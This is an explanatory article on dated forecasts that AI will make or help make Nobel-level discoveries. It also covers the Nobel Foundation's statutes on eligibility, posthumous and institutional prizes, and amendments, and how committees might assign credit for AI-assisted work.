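# Nobel Prize rules, the wait for the prize, and forecasts of Nobel-level discoveries by AI

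## What do forecasts of an AI Nobel predict?

The Nobel Prizes are yearly awards that the Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel set up in his will for those who "have conferred the greatest benefit" to humankind. Three of them are for the natural sciences: physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. They are the most famous honours in science, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now use them as a benchmark. Over the past decade, several have named a year by which an AI will make, or help to make, a discovery worthy of the prize. Some predict an actual prize and others only work of that standard, and they differ a good deal on how much of the work the AI would do.

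The most precisely dated forecast comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He made it on 20 May 2026 in a lecture at the University of Oxford hosted by HAI Lab (2026), and published the text in *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2026). He predicted that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system would "make a discovery that will subsequently get a Nobel Prize". He did not name a field for the discovery or give a probability. In the same list of predictions, he forecast AI that matters for biology in November 2026 and AI that designs its own successors in December 2028.

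In that sentence he predicted a discovery by a certain date and a prize at no stated date, but people who retold it tended to report only one of the two. Two days after the lecture, TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reported a "Nobel Prize-level breakthrough" within a year and did not mention his prediction of a prize. *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, by an audience member, softanimalsiyer, says that in April 2027 a joint human and AI team "wins a Nobel Prize". The committees announce the prizes in October, so nobody can win one in April. A commenter who called the lecture "my talk", presumably Clark, thanked the note-taker for an accurate write-up.

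### Three claims

Those three versions happen to match three claims that need keeping apart:

- Claim A: an AI is itself a laureate, the usual word for someone who has won a Nobel Prize.
- Claim B: people are the laureates, for a discovery that they made with an AI or that an AI made for them.
- Claim C: an AI makes a Nobel-level discovery, meaning one as important as those that win the prize, whether or not a prize ever follows.

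In his own words, Clark predicted B. TechCentral.ie reported this as C, and the note-taker's version, which puts the AI on the winning team, is close to A. C could come true next year while A remains impossible, because only living people and organisations are currently eligible. B can come true only if a prize committee agrees with the forecaster while the human discoverers are still alive.

In B, Clark must have meant a finding about the world that humans and an AI reach together. If B also covered prizes for building an AI, it would already have come true when he made the forecast. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

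Some statements quoted alongside these forecasts fit under none of the three letters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 of AI that would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", possibly as early as 2026. Clark told the news outlet POLITICO that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI would have "intellectual capabilities that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners". Gary Marcus quotes both lines to ridicule them in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*. Amodei and Clark were comparing ability, and neither predicted a particular discovery. Ability at that level does not guarantee a Nobel-level discovery, which also takes a question that is ready to be solved, equipment, time and some luck. Hardly any laureates have won twice, although they presumably kept most of their talent after the first prize.

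### The other forecasts

In 2016, Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which asks researchers to build, by 2050, an AI system that makes a Nobel-worthy discovery without human intervention. His is the oldest of the dates, but he set it as a goal, which is a weaker claim than a prediction. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of Jenna Ahart's 6 October 2025 article in Nature, describes the challenge and gives two dates that other people have predicted.

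Sam Rodriques, who runs the San Francisco research lab FutureHouse, told Ahart that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". He thought it was most likely to come in materials science or in research on diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. The "could" is Ahart's paraphrase, and it is hard to reconcile with "at the latest" because it expresses a possibility rather than a deadline. Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who helps to organise the challenge, said it was "almost certain that AI systems will get good enough to win Nobel prizes" and added, "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10." Counted from the interview, that is anywhere from 2035 to 2075. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) summarised the article the next day and put King's remark about 50 years or 10 at the bottom. The "soon" in its title fits Rodriques's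 forecast well enough, but only the early end of King's range.

Surveys have since measured the same expectation. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026 and found that 91% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The polling firm Morning Consult found that 39% of 10,980 US adults expected this in the same month, and 44% in a September survey of 7,613. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* describes the question differently, as being about what AI *will be able to do* by 2030 on eight tasks ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. If the pollsters used that wording, respondents could say yes because they thought AI would be capable of such a discovery, without expecting it to have made one.

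About a quarter of each group thought that current AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, but the groups disagreed about how fast AI will advance. TecnoAndroid notes that Anthropic's people work for a company whose value depends on expectations about AI's progress.

### How much of the work is the AI's?

Forecasts that make the same claim can still differ in what they expect the AI to contribute. Rodriques describes three waves. In the first, AI assists with specific tasks. In the second, it develops and evaluates hypotheses by searching literature and data. In the third, it asks its own questions and runs its own experiments. The Nobel Turing Challenge counts only research that an AI performs "fully or highly autonomously". One workable way to grade the AI's contribution is to ask who chose the question, who planned the work and who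 drew the conclusion.

An AI is a *helper* when people do all three and give it tasks. It is a *partner* when it takes over at least one of them. James Zou's group at Stanford gave an AI system a published COVID-19 paper and its RNA data. The system proposed that certain immune cells are more likely to swell as they die, an idea the paper had not explored. The AI was a partner because people chose the material and it found something new there. A discovery is *autonomous* when the AI does all three with little or no human direction.

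| Who, and when | Claim | The AI's share | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano, 2016 | C, as a goal | Autonomous | By 2050 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | None (ability) | Not stated | As early as 2026 |
| Clark to POLITICO | None (ability) | Not stated | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Rodriques, October 2025 | C | Autonomous, from the context | By 2030 "at the latest" |
| King, October 2025 | C, in words that suggest A | Autonomous, from the context | 10 or 50 years |
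| Clark, May 2026 | B | Partner | Discovery April 2027, prize undated |
| Anthropic staff (91%) and US adults (39%), August 2026 | C, perhaps only as ability | Not stated | By 2030 |

### The case against

Some of the best-known doubters dispute Rodriques's forecast in this table, but their objections do not contradict Clark's. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Ahart that he is "very supportive of claims that AI can accelerate science", but he considers it hype to claim that science can do without human scientists. Marcus likewise expects the AI of 2026 or 2027 to be valuable to future laureates, and doubts only that AIs will conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work on their own in the next few years. Both could still be right if a human team working with an AI made a Nobel-winning discovery in April 2027.

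The disagreement is serious and concerns each part of an autonomous discovery. Kambhampati argues that AI systems will struggle to ask new questions because they know the world only through the data that people give them. Ahart's article also describes a study in which an AI model predicted how a planet orbits its star but could not reproduce the physical laws behind the orbit. This is decent evidence that a model can predict well without understanding. It is weaker evidence that AI cannot produce a prizeworthy result, because AlphaFold also predicts protein structures without supplying a theory of how proteins fold, and its developers won a Nobel Prize.

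Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California thinks that AI needs what she calls meta-reasoning, the ability to examine its own reasoning, judge which experiments are worth doing and revise a theory when the results come in. She expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to stay distant if large language models (the technology behind chatbots) keep crowding out other research. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his team tested 57 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The agents completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time, but they completed a whole project, from idea to experiment to full report, only 1% of the time.

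Rough arithmetic shows how both figures can be true. If a project were a chain of independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance of finishing would fall to about 1% after 13 steps. At 95% per step, the same project would succeed about half the time. Real projects are messier, but a moderate gain in reliability may still greatly raise the chance of finishing, and Downey's figures date from 2025.

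The evidence since then consists of single cases, which are weaker evidence than a rerun of his tests would be. The clearest is a challenge that Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, put to AI companies in 2026. He asked for a calculation from his old subfield: an amplitude (a quantity physicists use to work out how particles scatter) in a simplified theory, taken to nine "loops", or successive levels of precision. He chose it because researchers knew how to do it in principle, but it required too much computation to be practical. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude met the challenge within about a month. This partly answers Downey's worry about long chains of work, but it doesn't address Kambhampati's, because a human chose the problem.

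Two days earlier, on 23 September, Anthropic had announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, describes critics' objection that AI companies present AI as the discoverer in such results, when a microscope would count as a tool. The critics argue that new knowledge comes from collaboration and an ever-growing set of instruments. If they are right, even humans rarely make discoveries as independently as the top of the autonomy scale describes.

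Later cases are harder to judge. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with extensive use of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and posted on 25 November. OpenAI supplied the computing power. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the whole thing a "publicity stunt".

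Several laureates doubt that AI will manage the last part, drawing the conclusion. Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that a Nobel-worthy discovery "is not just making the discovery", because someone has to see that the result matters and show others how it changes the science. His example is the Vikings, who reached America centuries before Columbus but changed nothing by doing so. Omar Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate, now designs crystals with ChatGPT's help and says it let him make progress in two weeks that might once have taken ten years, but he does not expect AI to matter more than the humans in prizewinning research in his lifetime. Other laureates are more hopeful. Craig Mello, who won in 2006, thinks AI might ultimately run entire research programmes without human input, though he gave no date.

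### Is "Nobel" only shorthand?

One might reply to this sorting that nobody means the medal literally. A coach who calls a swimmer Olympic-class isn't promising anything about the next Games, and "Nobel-level" may likewise be a way to say "very important". Pyotr Zagrebelny, who heads a Russian AI company, read Clark roughly this way in TASS's *Эксперт Загребельный рассказал, поможет ли ИИ совершать открытия*. He took the forecast as a sign of AI's new role in science, not as a promise that a machine will get the prize. On this view, the rules about who may win and the years laureates wait have no bearing on the forecasts.

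Much of this argument is correct for claim C, because a rule about eligibility cannot make a discovery less important. It does not defend Clark's published sentence, which says that the discovery will get the prize. Claim C also lacks the judge and public verdict that come with the prize, so a forecaster who relies on it has to say who decides that a discovery is important enough, and when.

Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Ahart that he looks for a discovery that is useful and rich in impact and that opens a door to further understanding. These criteria are sensible, but a discovery's impact and the understanding it leads to mostly become clear later, whereas a forecast for 2030 has to be judged in about 2030. Zagrebelny's criteria have the same problem because they include verification, reproducibility and recognition by other scientists.

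Different readings of a forecast can give opposite answers about a discovery in mathematics. Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced with Claude a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof had passed its main technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not accepted it. Even if the proof is correct, it could never count under claim B, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. If "Nobel-level" just means "very important", a correct proof clearly would count, and somebody who expects such a discovery by 2030 could say that it has already happened.

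Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold have to settle this, because someone must eventually mark the question yes or no. Among the forecasters in the table, Kitano comes closest to offering a test. A machine wins his challenge if its discovery is on a par with top-level human research, but someone still has to judge whether it is.

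## Who can receive a Nobel Prize, and could an AI?

Whether an AI can itself be a laureate (claim A above) depends first on the will that Alfred Nobel signed on 27 November 1895 and on the statutes of the Nobel Foundation, the private institution that has managed his money since 1900. The Foundation pays for the prizes, and four prize-awarding bodies choose the winners: the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for physics and chemistry, the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet (a medical university in Stockholm) for physiology or medicine, the Swedish Academy for literature, and the Norwegian Nobel Committee for peace.

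### What Nobel fixed in his will

§1 of the statutes contains the relevant part of the will. Nobel wanted the yearly income from his fortune to go in five equal parts to those who had done the most good for humankind "during the preceding year". In each field the winner is "the person" who did the best work. The physics prize is for a discovery or invention, the chemistry prize for a discovery or improvement, and the medicine prize for a discovery only. The wording matters somewhat for AI, because software that people build is more naturally an invention than a discovery. When the Academy of Sciences gave the 2024 physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, it cited both discoveries and inventions.

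Nobel did not create a prize for mathematics. The Jakarta Post's *Five things to know about the Nobel prizes* (2019) explains that the applied sciences were in favour at the beginning of the 20th century, when the contribution of mathematics to humanity was less obvious. Mathematical work can still win if it answers a question in one of Nobel's fields. Roger Penrose shared the 2020 physics prize for showing, with a mathematical argument, that general relativity robustly predicts the formation of black holes. An AI that is good at proofs would also need to answer a question in one of those fields.

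The prize-awarding bodies have never followed the words "during the preceding year" strictly. Under §2, the prizes are for the most recent achievements, and for older works "only if their significance has not become apparent until recently". That is a generous reading of a plain phrase, and awarding a prize to an AI would require an equally generous reading of "person".

### How a work comes up for a prize

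Under §3, a written work is eligible only once it has been published, either in print or in another form that the body awarding the prize accepts. A result that an AI company keeps to itself can't win, but a preprint or a post on the company's website might if the Academy accepted it.

Somebody also has to nominate the work. §7 requires a written nomination from a person with the right to make one, and it rules out any "personal application". The bodies consider the nominations that reach them in the twelve months up to 1 February, so a discovery made in April 2027 could enter the 2028 round at the earliest. For physics and chemistry, the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* set out who may nominate:

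- members of the Academy and of its two Nobel committees
- past laureates in physics and chemistry
- professors of those subjects in the Nordic countries
- holders of similar posts at six or more other universities that the Academy selects
- any other scientist whom the Academy invites

Demis Hassabis gained the right to nominate when he won the chemistry prize. The rules don't settle whether he would be making a personal application if he nominated Google DeepMind, the company he leads. They do bar an AI from nominating itself, as they would a human scientist.

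In physics and in chemistry, a five-member committee reviews the nominations and reports to the Academy by the end of September. The Academy then votes. Under §10, nobody can appeal the result, and the nominations and the committee's opinions stay secret. A prize-awarding body may open its files to historians after 50 years at the earliest, and in physics and chemistry the files on a named person's research normally stay closed while that person is alive. Somebody may already have nominated an AI, but if that happened in the 2026 round, outsiders could not learn of it from the files before 2076.

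### Sharing a prize

§4 allows a prize-awarding body to divide a prize between two works and among at most three people. The 2011 prize in medicine reached both limits. The Nobel Assembly at Karolinska gave half jointly to Bruce Beutler and Jules Hoffmann for discoveries about how innate immunity is activated, and the other half to Ralph Steinman for discovering the dendritic cell, a type of immune cell (*Press release*, 2011).

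The limit of three people per prize was introduced after the prizes began. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* (Sundbärg, 1904) summarises the statutes that the Swedish government ratified in June 1900. According to this summary, when two or more people had produced a work together, the prize went to "all participants in common", with no maximum. The oldest limit on sharing applied to the number of prizes, not people. In the 1898 settlement of their dispute over Nobel's will, his heirs insisted that no yearly prize ever be divided into more than three.

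### Prizes for the dead

Nobel's will does not specify whether a winner has to be alive. The rule comes from the statutes, and it used to be looser. FromThePage's *Letter to May Wright Sewall* includes an early English translation of §4. Under that version, the work of someone who had died could not win unless the death came after "a proposal" for the prize had been properly submitted, so a nominee who died in the spring could still win in the autumn.

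Two people, both Swedes, won this way. The poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt received the literature prize in 1931. Dag Hammarskjöld, the secretary-general of the United Nations, died in a plane crash in 1961 and received the peace prize later that year. DW's *Nobel Prize records* confirms that both men died after their nomination and before the announcement. No scientist has benefited from the exception.

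The Foundation tightened the rule in 1974. Since then, according to its *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Literature*, a prize can go to a dead person only if they died after the announcement. The cut-off had been the nomination, about eight months earlier for a nomination that arrives on 1 February. §4 now bars "work produced by a person since deceased" but allows the prize to be presented if a winner dies before receiving it.

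Steinman's award did not fit either half of that rule. He died on 30 September 2011. The Nobel Assembly announced his prize at 11.30 on 3 October, not knowing he had died, and heard the news at 14.30 from the president of Rockefeller University, where he had worked. The Foundation's Board met that afternoon and let the award stand. According to the Nobel Foundation's *Ralph Steinman remains Nobel Laureate* (2011), the Board held that the rule was meant to prevent anyone from *deliberately* giving a prize to a dead person. Because the Assembly had acted in good faith, the Board considered the case closer to that of a laureate who dies between the announcement and the ceremony.

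DW says the rule was "broken" in 2011. That is fair under the wording of §4, because Steinman was already dead when the Assembly announced his prize. The Board relied on the rule's purpose instead and reasoned that the deciding factor was what the Assembly knew. By that reasoning, the Assembly could not have named him if the call from New York had come before 11.30. The episode shows that the Foundation will put a rule's purpose above its wording when the wording gives a result that nobody wanted.

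### Institutions

The last sentence of §4 lets each prize-awarding body, including the two that award the science prizes, decide whether its prize may go to "an institution or association". Sundbärg lists this rule among those of 1900, so it is as old as the prizes.

Only the peace committee has given its prize to organisations. The awards on the Foundation's list of *Nobel Prize awarded organisations* are peace prizes, including a 1904 award for work on the laws of war and three for the International Committee of the Red Cross. From 1901 to 2023, 27 different organisations won a Nobel Prize of any kind and 27 won the peace prize, so none can have won for science. The science prizes of 2024, 2025 and 2026 also went to named people. Boston 25 News' *A list of this year’s Nobel Prize winners* gives the 2026 names. The 2026 physics prize went to Francis Halzen alone, though the IceCube neutrino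 detector he conceived is the work of a large collaboration.

An AI laboratory could nevertheless win a science prize under the present statutes. The Academy of Sciences would first have to decide that its physics or chemistry prize may go to an institution. A qualified nominator would then propose the laboratory before 1 February, and the committee and the Academy would treat it like any other candidate. The statutes do not define "institution" or "association", so they do not clearly exclude a company. The peace committee has already honoured a business, Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which makes small loans to poor people and shared the 2006 prize with its founder, Muhammad Yunus.

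So the obstacle to honouring a laboratory is 125 years of practice, which the Academy could end with a vote. It had an obvious occasion to honour a company in 2024, but chose two individuals from Google DeepMind instead. Even if it did choose a company, claim A would still be false, because the laureate would be the organisation of people that owns the AI, not the AI itself.

### The case for an AI laureate

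The Nobel statutes do not contain the word "machine", and no clause requires a laureate to be human. In *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, discusses the word "person" in Nobel's will. He notes that the peace prize can go to institutions and associations, and asks whether it could also go to "other non-human entities, such as an AI system". He does not think an AI laureate is impossible, and he suspects the question may depend on legal technicalities.

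The history of the statutes gives him some support. Nobel wrote of "the person", in the singular, and "the preceding year", but the prize-awarding bodies now routinely split a prize among three people and reward old work. If they can interpret those words so freely, it is hard to see why they should read "person" strictly.

The common objection that a laureate has to be alive is weaker than it looks. §4 excludes the work of a person who has since died, and something that was never alive can't have died. The rule's purpose, as the Board identified it in 2011, also has nothing to do with machines. The rule would bar an AI only if one read into it a requirement to be a living person, and the exclusion would then depend on the word "person".

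If "person" means a human being, an AI is ineligible, and institutions are eligible only because §4 makes an exception for them. If it means a legal person, it also covers companies and associations, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own name. No AI system can do any of this today, so an AI is ineligible under that meaning too. If a country granted an AI legal personhood, the AI could become eligible under the legal meaning without any change to the Nobel rules, but it would still be ineligible if "person" means a human being.

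The statutes make more sense if "person" means a human being. If the drafters had thought the word already covered every legal entity, they would hardly have needed a separate sentence to admit institutions, and that sentence admits only institutions and associations. This is the best textual argument against an AI laureate. Cristianini's example of peace prizes for organisations counts against his own position, because those prizes rest on an express permission that AI systems do not have.

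§9 also creates smaller practical difficulties. Each winner receives a cheque, a diploma and a gold medal, and must cash the cheque by 1 October of the following year or lose the money. An AI cannot legally own money, so someone else would have to hold it or it would go back to the Foundation. But a laureate can receive the honour without the money. Hitler forbade three German scientists to accept their prizes, and they later received only the diploma and the medal. Laureates should also lecture on their work "whenever this is possible", which is probably the one duty an AI could already perform.

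People might also get around the problem by setting up an association whose only activity is to run a particular AI, perhaps under the AI's own name. The Academy could then award the prize to the association under the institution clause. The association would be the official laureate, but newspapers would surely report that a machine had won, and a bet on claim A would be hard to settle.

If the Academy simply named an AI, nobody could appeal under §10. It is less clear whether the Nobel Foundation would have to accept the choice, since in 2011 the Foundation's Board, not the Nobel Assembly, considered whether an announced prize complied with the statutes. The Foundation claims "ultimate responsibility for fulfilling the intentions in Alfred Nobel's will", but also promises the prize-awarding bodies independence in choosing recipients. An AI laureate might bring those two commitments into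 conflict, and there is no precedent for how the Foundation would resolve it.

### What Nobel officials said in Seoul

In October 2023, the Nobel Prize Museum in Stockholm held a public discussion with three researchers on whether an AI could receive a Nobel Prize, which the Swedish university KTH advertised in *Can AI receive a Nobel Prize?* (2023). People inside the Nobel system made their most recent statements on the question in Seoul on 20 September 2026, at the Nobel Foundation's *Nobel Prize Dialogue* (2026) about AI and science.

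Hanna Stjärne, then the Foundation's executive director, told the audience that an achievement must have benefited humankind to receive the prize, and that the Foundation would keep to this principle. According to the South Korean daily 세계일보 (2026), she added that the growing importance of AI in research does affect the prize, but that the criteria will not change. Eva Olsson, a physicist at Chalmers University of Technology and a member of the Nobel Committee for Physics, said that the committee's job is to find out who made an invention or innovation first, and that the arrival of AI would not change how it identifies laureates.

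In that report, neither of them explicitly ruled out an AI laureate. Stjärne's principle concerns what a discovery does for people, and a machine's discovery could easily meet it. Olsson's remark is stronger evidence against an AI laureate. If the committee keeps looking for whoever made a discovery first, as it always has, it will look for people, because it has never named anything else. But her test may be harder to apply than she suggested. When an AI has done much of the work, the person who posed the problem, the person who checked the answer and the team that built the system could each claim to have been first.

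Stjärne and Olsson were describing current policy, which a future Academy could drop. Stjärne had no vote on the laureates, and she no longer speaks for the Foundation. News' *Executive director of Nobel Foundation steps down* (2026) reports that she resigned on 16 October for personal and health-related reasons. Olsson is one of five members of a committee that advises the Academy. Still, current policy is the best guide for the next few years, so laureates will probably be human.

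The laureates at the same event disagreed with one another more openly. *AI 발전하더라도 인간 역할은 변함 없어* (유, 2026) reports that Brian Schmidt, who shared the 2011 physics prize, expects a completely different era for science once AI can ask questions and pursue them. Asked whether an AI could then receive a Nobel Prize, he said no, and he argued that the people who use an AI, not the AI, must take responsibility. Craig Mello replied that the prize celebrates discoveries and asked why, then, an AI shouldn't be able to win one.

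Mello and Schmidt are each partly right about the rules. As Mello's argument requires, the test in §5 applies only to the work, which experience or expert scrutiny must have shown to be of outstanding importance. But the prize then goes to a person, a step Mello leaves out. Schmidt's concern about responsibility is a good reason for limiting the prize to humans, but the statutes do not require a laureate to answer for the consequences of a discovery.

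### Changing the rules

If the Nobel bodies ever wanted an AI laureate, the simplest way would be to amend §4 to add AI systems to the institutions and associations that a prize-awarding body may honour. Under §23, any prize-awarding body, the Foundation's Board or the trustees (delegates elected by the bodies) can propose an amendment. The bodies then vote. The Academy of Sciences has two votes and the other three bodies have one each, and a proposal needs at least three of the five votes. The Board then decides whether to adopt it.

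The Academy of Sciences could therefore carry a proposal with the support of any one other body. Without the Academy, all three of the others would have to agree. But if a change affects only one body's interests, the Board cannot adopt it without that body's approval. For instance, the other three could not open the physics and chemistry prizes to machines against the Academy's will. A body that does not respond within four months of receiving notice of a proposal does not hold it up.

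Amendments to the Nobel statutes are not unusual. *Sweden* (Guinchard, 1914), a later edition of the national handbook, mentions additions from August 1910. The three-person limit and the 1974 rule on posthumous prizes both changed §4, which would also have to change to admit AI systems. Those two changes made it harder to win. But admitting AI systems would add a new kind of laureate, which no amendment to the science prizes has done so far.

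The will is much harder to alter. Under §1 the Foundation must observe Nobel's provisions together with the explanations in the statutes, so an amendment can interpret his words but cannot replace them. It could not add mathematics to the five fields, move the physics prize to another academy, or drop the condition that the work must benefit humankind. The 1898 settlement with the heirs adds some fixed principles. The bodies must award each prize at least once every five years, a prize must amount to at least 60% of the share of the fund's yearly income available for it, and no prize may be divided more than three ways.

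None of those principles concerns who may win. In the same settlement, the heirs gave up, for themselves and their descendants, the right to protest against later explanations of the will or additions to it, so Nobel's family probably couldn't stop an amendment in favour of AI. Swedish law might, because some amendments need a public authority's permission under the Swedish Foundations Act, according to the Academy's rules for physics and chemistry. Whether this one would need permission again depends on whether calling an AI a "person" explains Nobel's word or changes it. It would stretch the word further than the bodies have so far, since even an institution consists of people.

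A prize can be added without changing Nobel's will. In 1968 Sweden's central bank gave the Nobel Foundation money for a prize in economic sciences, which the Academy of Sciences awards alongside the others. The Foundation's *Statutes for the prize in economic sciences* are separate from its general statutes, and either the Academy or the Foundation's Board can propose changes to them. With the Foundation's consent, another donor could in theory pay for a prize in mathematics, or one open to machines. Like the economics prize, which some people still say isn't a real Nobel, it would not be one of the five prizes that Nobel created.

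## If an AI makes the discovery, who could be given the prize?

The rules bar an AI from being a laureate, but people can still win a prize in the ordinary way for a discovery they make with one, as claim B requires. Under §4 a prize goes to the people who "produced" the work, so the committee must be able to name at least one living person who did. The Nobel Foundation's statutes do not define "produced", which caused little trouble while only people did research.

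### What the 2024 prizes rewarded

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences came closest to addressing this question in 2024, when two of its prizes involved AI. It gave half of the chemistry prize to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer and the other half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction". The Academy's *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) credits Hassabis and Jumper with developing an AI model that solved a 50-year-old problem. Heiner Linke, who chaired the chemistry committee, called this a discovery in the press release, which is reproduced in Complexity Digest's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024).

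With AlphaFold, people chose the question and planned the work, and the AI predicted the protein structures. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis told the Google executive James Manyika that an average protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes, far too many to check one by one. Over 30 to 40 years, structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 real structures, which he said was "just about enough" for an AI to learn the patterns. His team then spent a year using AlphaFold to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science.

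The Academy rewarded the method, not any of those 200 million answers. It did the same in physics, where John Hopfield had created a memory that stores and reconstructs patterns and Geoffrey Hinton had invented a way for a network to find properties in data by itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) describes both as foundations of today's machine learning. In the Academy's press release (2024), Ellen Moons, who then chaired the physics committee, cited physicists' use of neural networks to develop new materials as evidence that the laureates' work had benefited people, but the prize citation doesn't name any such material.

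The Academy had clear reasons to prefer the methods. Thousands of researchers can use a method, so it does much more good than any one result, and its inventors are easier to identify than the author of a prediction that a computer made in seconds. The citations honour five people for things they built or found, though many people on X took the prizes as recognition of AI and not of the laureates, according to Chemistry World's *Did AI just win the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry?* The 2024 prizes are good evidence that building an AI can win someone a Nobel Prize, but they are not a precedent for awarding one for a discovery that an AI makes.

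### Credit for the work of hundreds

Large physics experiments are a nearer precedent, because with these too the Academy has had to choose a few people from many contributors. IceCube, the detector behind the 2026 physics prize, uses Antarctic ice to catch neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with anything. Francis Halzen first presented plans for it in 1988 (Ronald, 2026, *Nobel Prize in physics awarded to Francis Halzen*). The detector has 5,160 light sensors on 86 cables. It was finished in 2011 and within two years had detected 28 high-energy neutrinos from space (NDTV, 2026). The Academy gave Halzen the whole prize, citing his "decisive contributions" to the observatory and the discovery.

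Rainer Weiss, Barry Barish and Kip Thorne won the 2017 prize for LIGO, the detector that first picked up gravitational waves, though the key papers had almost 1,000 authors. Martin Rees, then Britain's astronomer royal, pointed out this contrast in CNN's *What the Nobel Prizes get wrong about science* (2023) and added that the people a committee singles out from a team are not obviously its dominant figures.

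Dharmapalan (2026), in *Why is the nobel still Individual?*, calls IceCube "hardly the product of one individual" and wants the Academy to name the collaboration as laureate, with a few leaders as its representatives. §4 already allows the Academy to name a collaboration. He blames much of the problem on the limit of three people, but his figures suggest that the limit is only part of the cause. Before 2026 the Academy had given the physics prize to one person 47 times, to two people 33 times and to three people 39 times, so in two thirds of those years it named fewer people than it could have. In 2026 it chose to name Halzen alone, though it could have included two of his colleagues.

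The usual defence of the three-person limit is that somebody has to have the idea. Richard Fitzgerald, who edits Physics Today, told Ronald that IceCube needed hundreds of people, "but it all started with one person". This is a fair point about Halzen, who spent decades on a plan that few people thought would work, but it is less convincing for experiments with several founders. Albert Fert, a 2007 physics laureate, argues in Milliyet's *Ödülü kaç kişi almalı?*, a Turkish version of an AFP report, that a prize for a team of ten would lose its impact. That is an argument about the prize's standing, and it doesn't show that three names describe the work accurately.

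The chemistry committee cannot put a prize forward if it can't narrow a discovery down to a few discoverers, its secretary, Peter Brzezinski, told CNN. The committee asks experts around the world to describe a field, its main discoveries and the people who contributed most. Its members also read the literature and write their own reports. With time, he wrote, this often produces a short list. The mapping of the human genome, which involved hundreds of scientists, is often predicted to win but never has. Nobody outside the committees knows whether the number of contributors is the reason, but Brzezinski's answer makes that plausible.

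So the Academy can honour a discovery that hundreds of people and many computers contributed to, as long as it can identify a person who was central to it. How easily it could do that for an AI's discovery depends on what the people involved did.

### A scientist directs an AI

Omar Yaghi's work on crystals is a good example of a scientist being in charge. He told Grove that his group wrote a page and a half about its chemistry and the checks it needed, and gave this to ChatGPT. Most of the reply was obvious, but it included a few suggestions that the group "would never have thought about". After three rounds of experiments, the group had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported before.

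If that material turned out to deserve a prize, a committee would have little trouble with §4. Yaghi's group posed the problem, made the crystals and judged the result. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would have about as much claim to the discovery as a microscope maker has to what a biologist sees through the microscope. Stefan Hell won a Nobel Prize for a microscopy technique that shows details too fine for ordinary light microscopes. Biologists who use it can win prizes for their discoveries without sharing the credit with him, and the same division should work for AI.

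The chatbot's suggestions that nobody in the group would have thought of complicate this a little, because a student who had made them might well have expected to be listed as an author. But prize committees have often left out students and junior colleagues, so leaving out a chatbot would hardly trouble them. The risk that the work will be passed over is small, and no larger than for any other good work in chemistry.

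### A company's system finds something nobody asked for

Deciding who could be given the prize is harder when people only point the AI in a direction. The best-documented example, though far from Nobel-level, is the enzyme system that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's team wanted new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the gene for an unusual-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent filed a report, and human scientists then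 ran the laboratory experiments.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic named the enzymes ARTs but does not yet know what they do.

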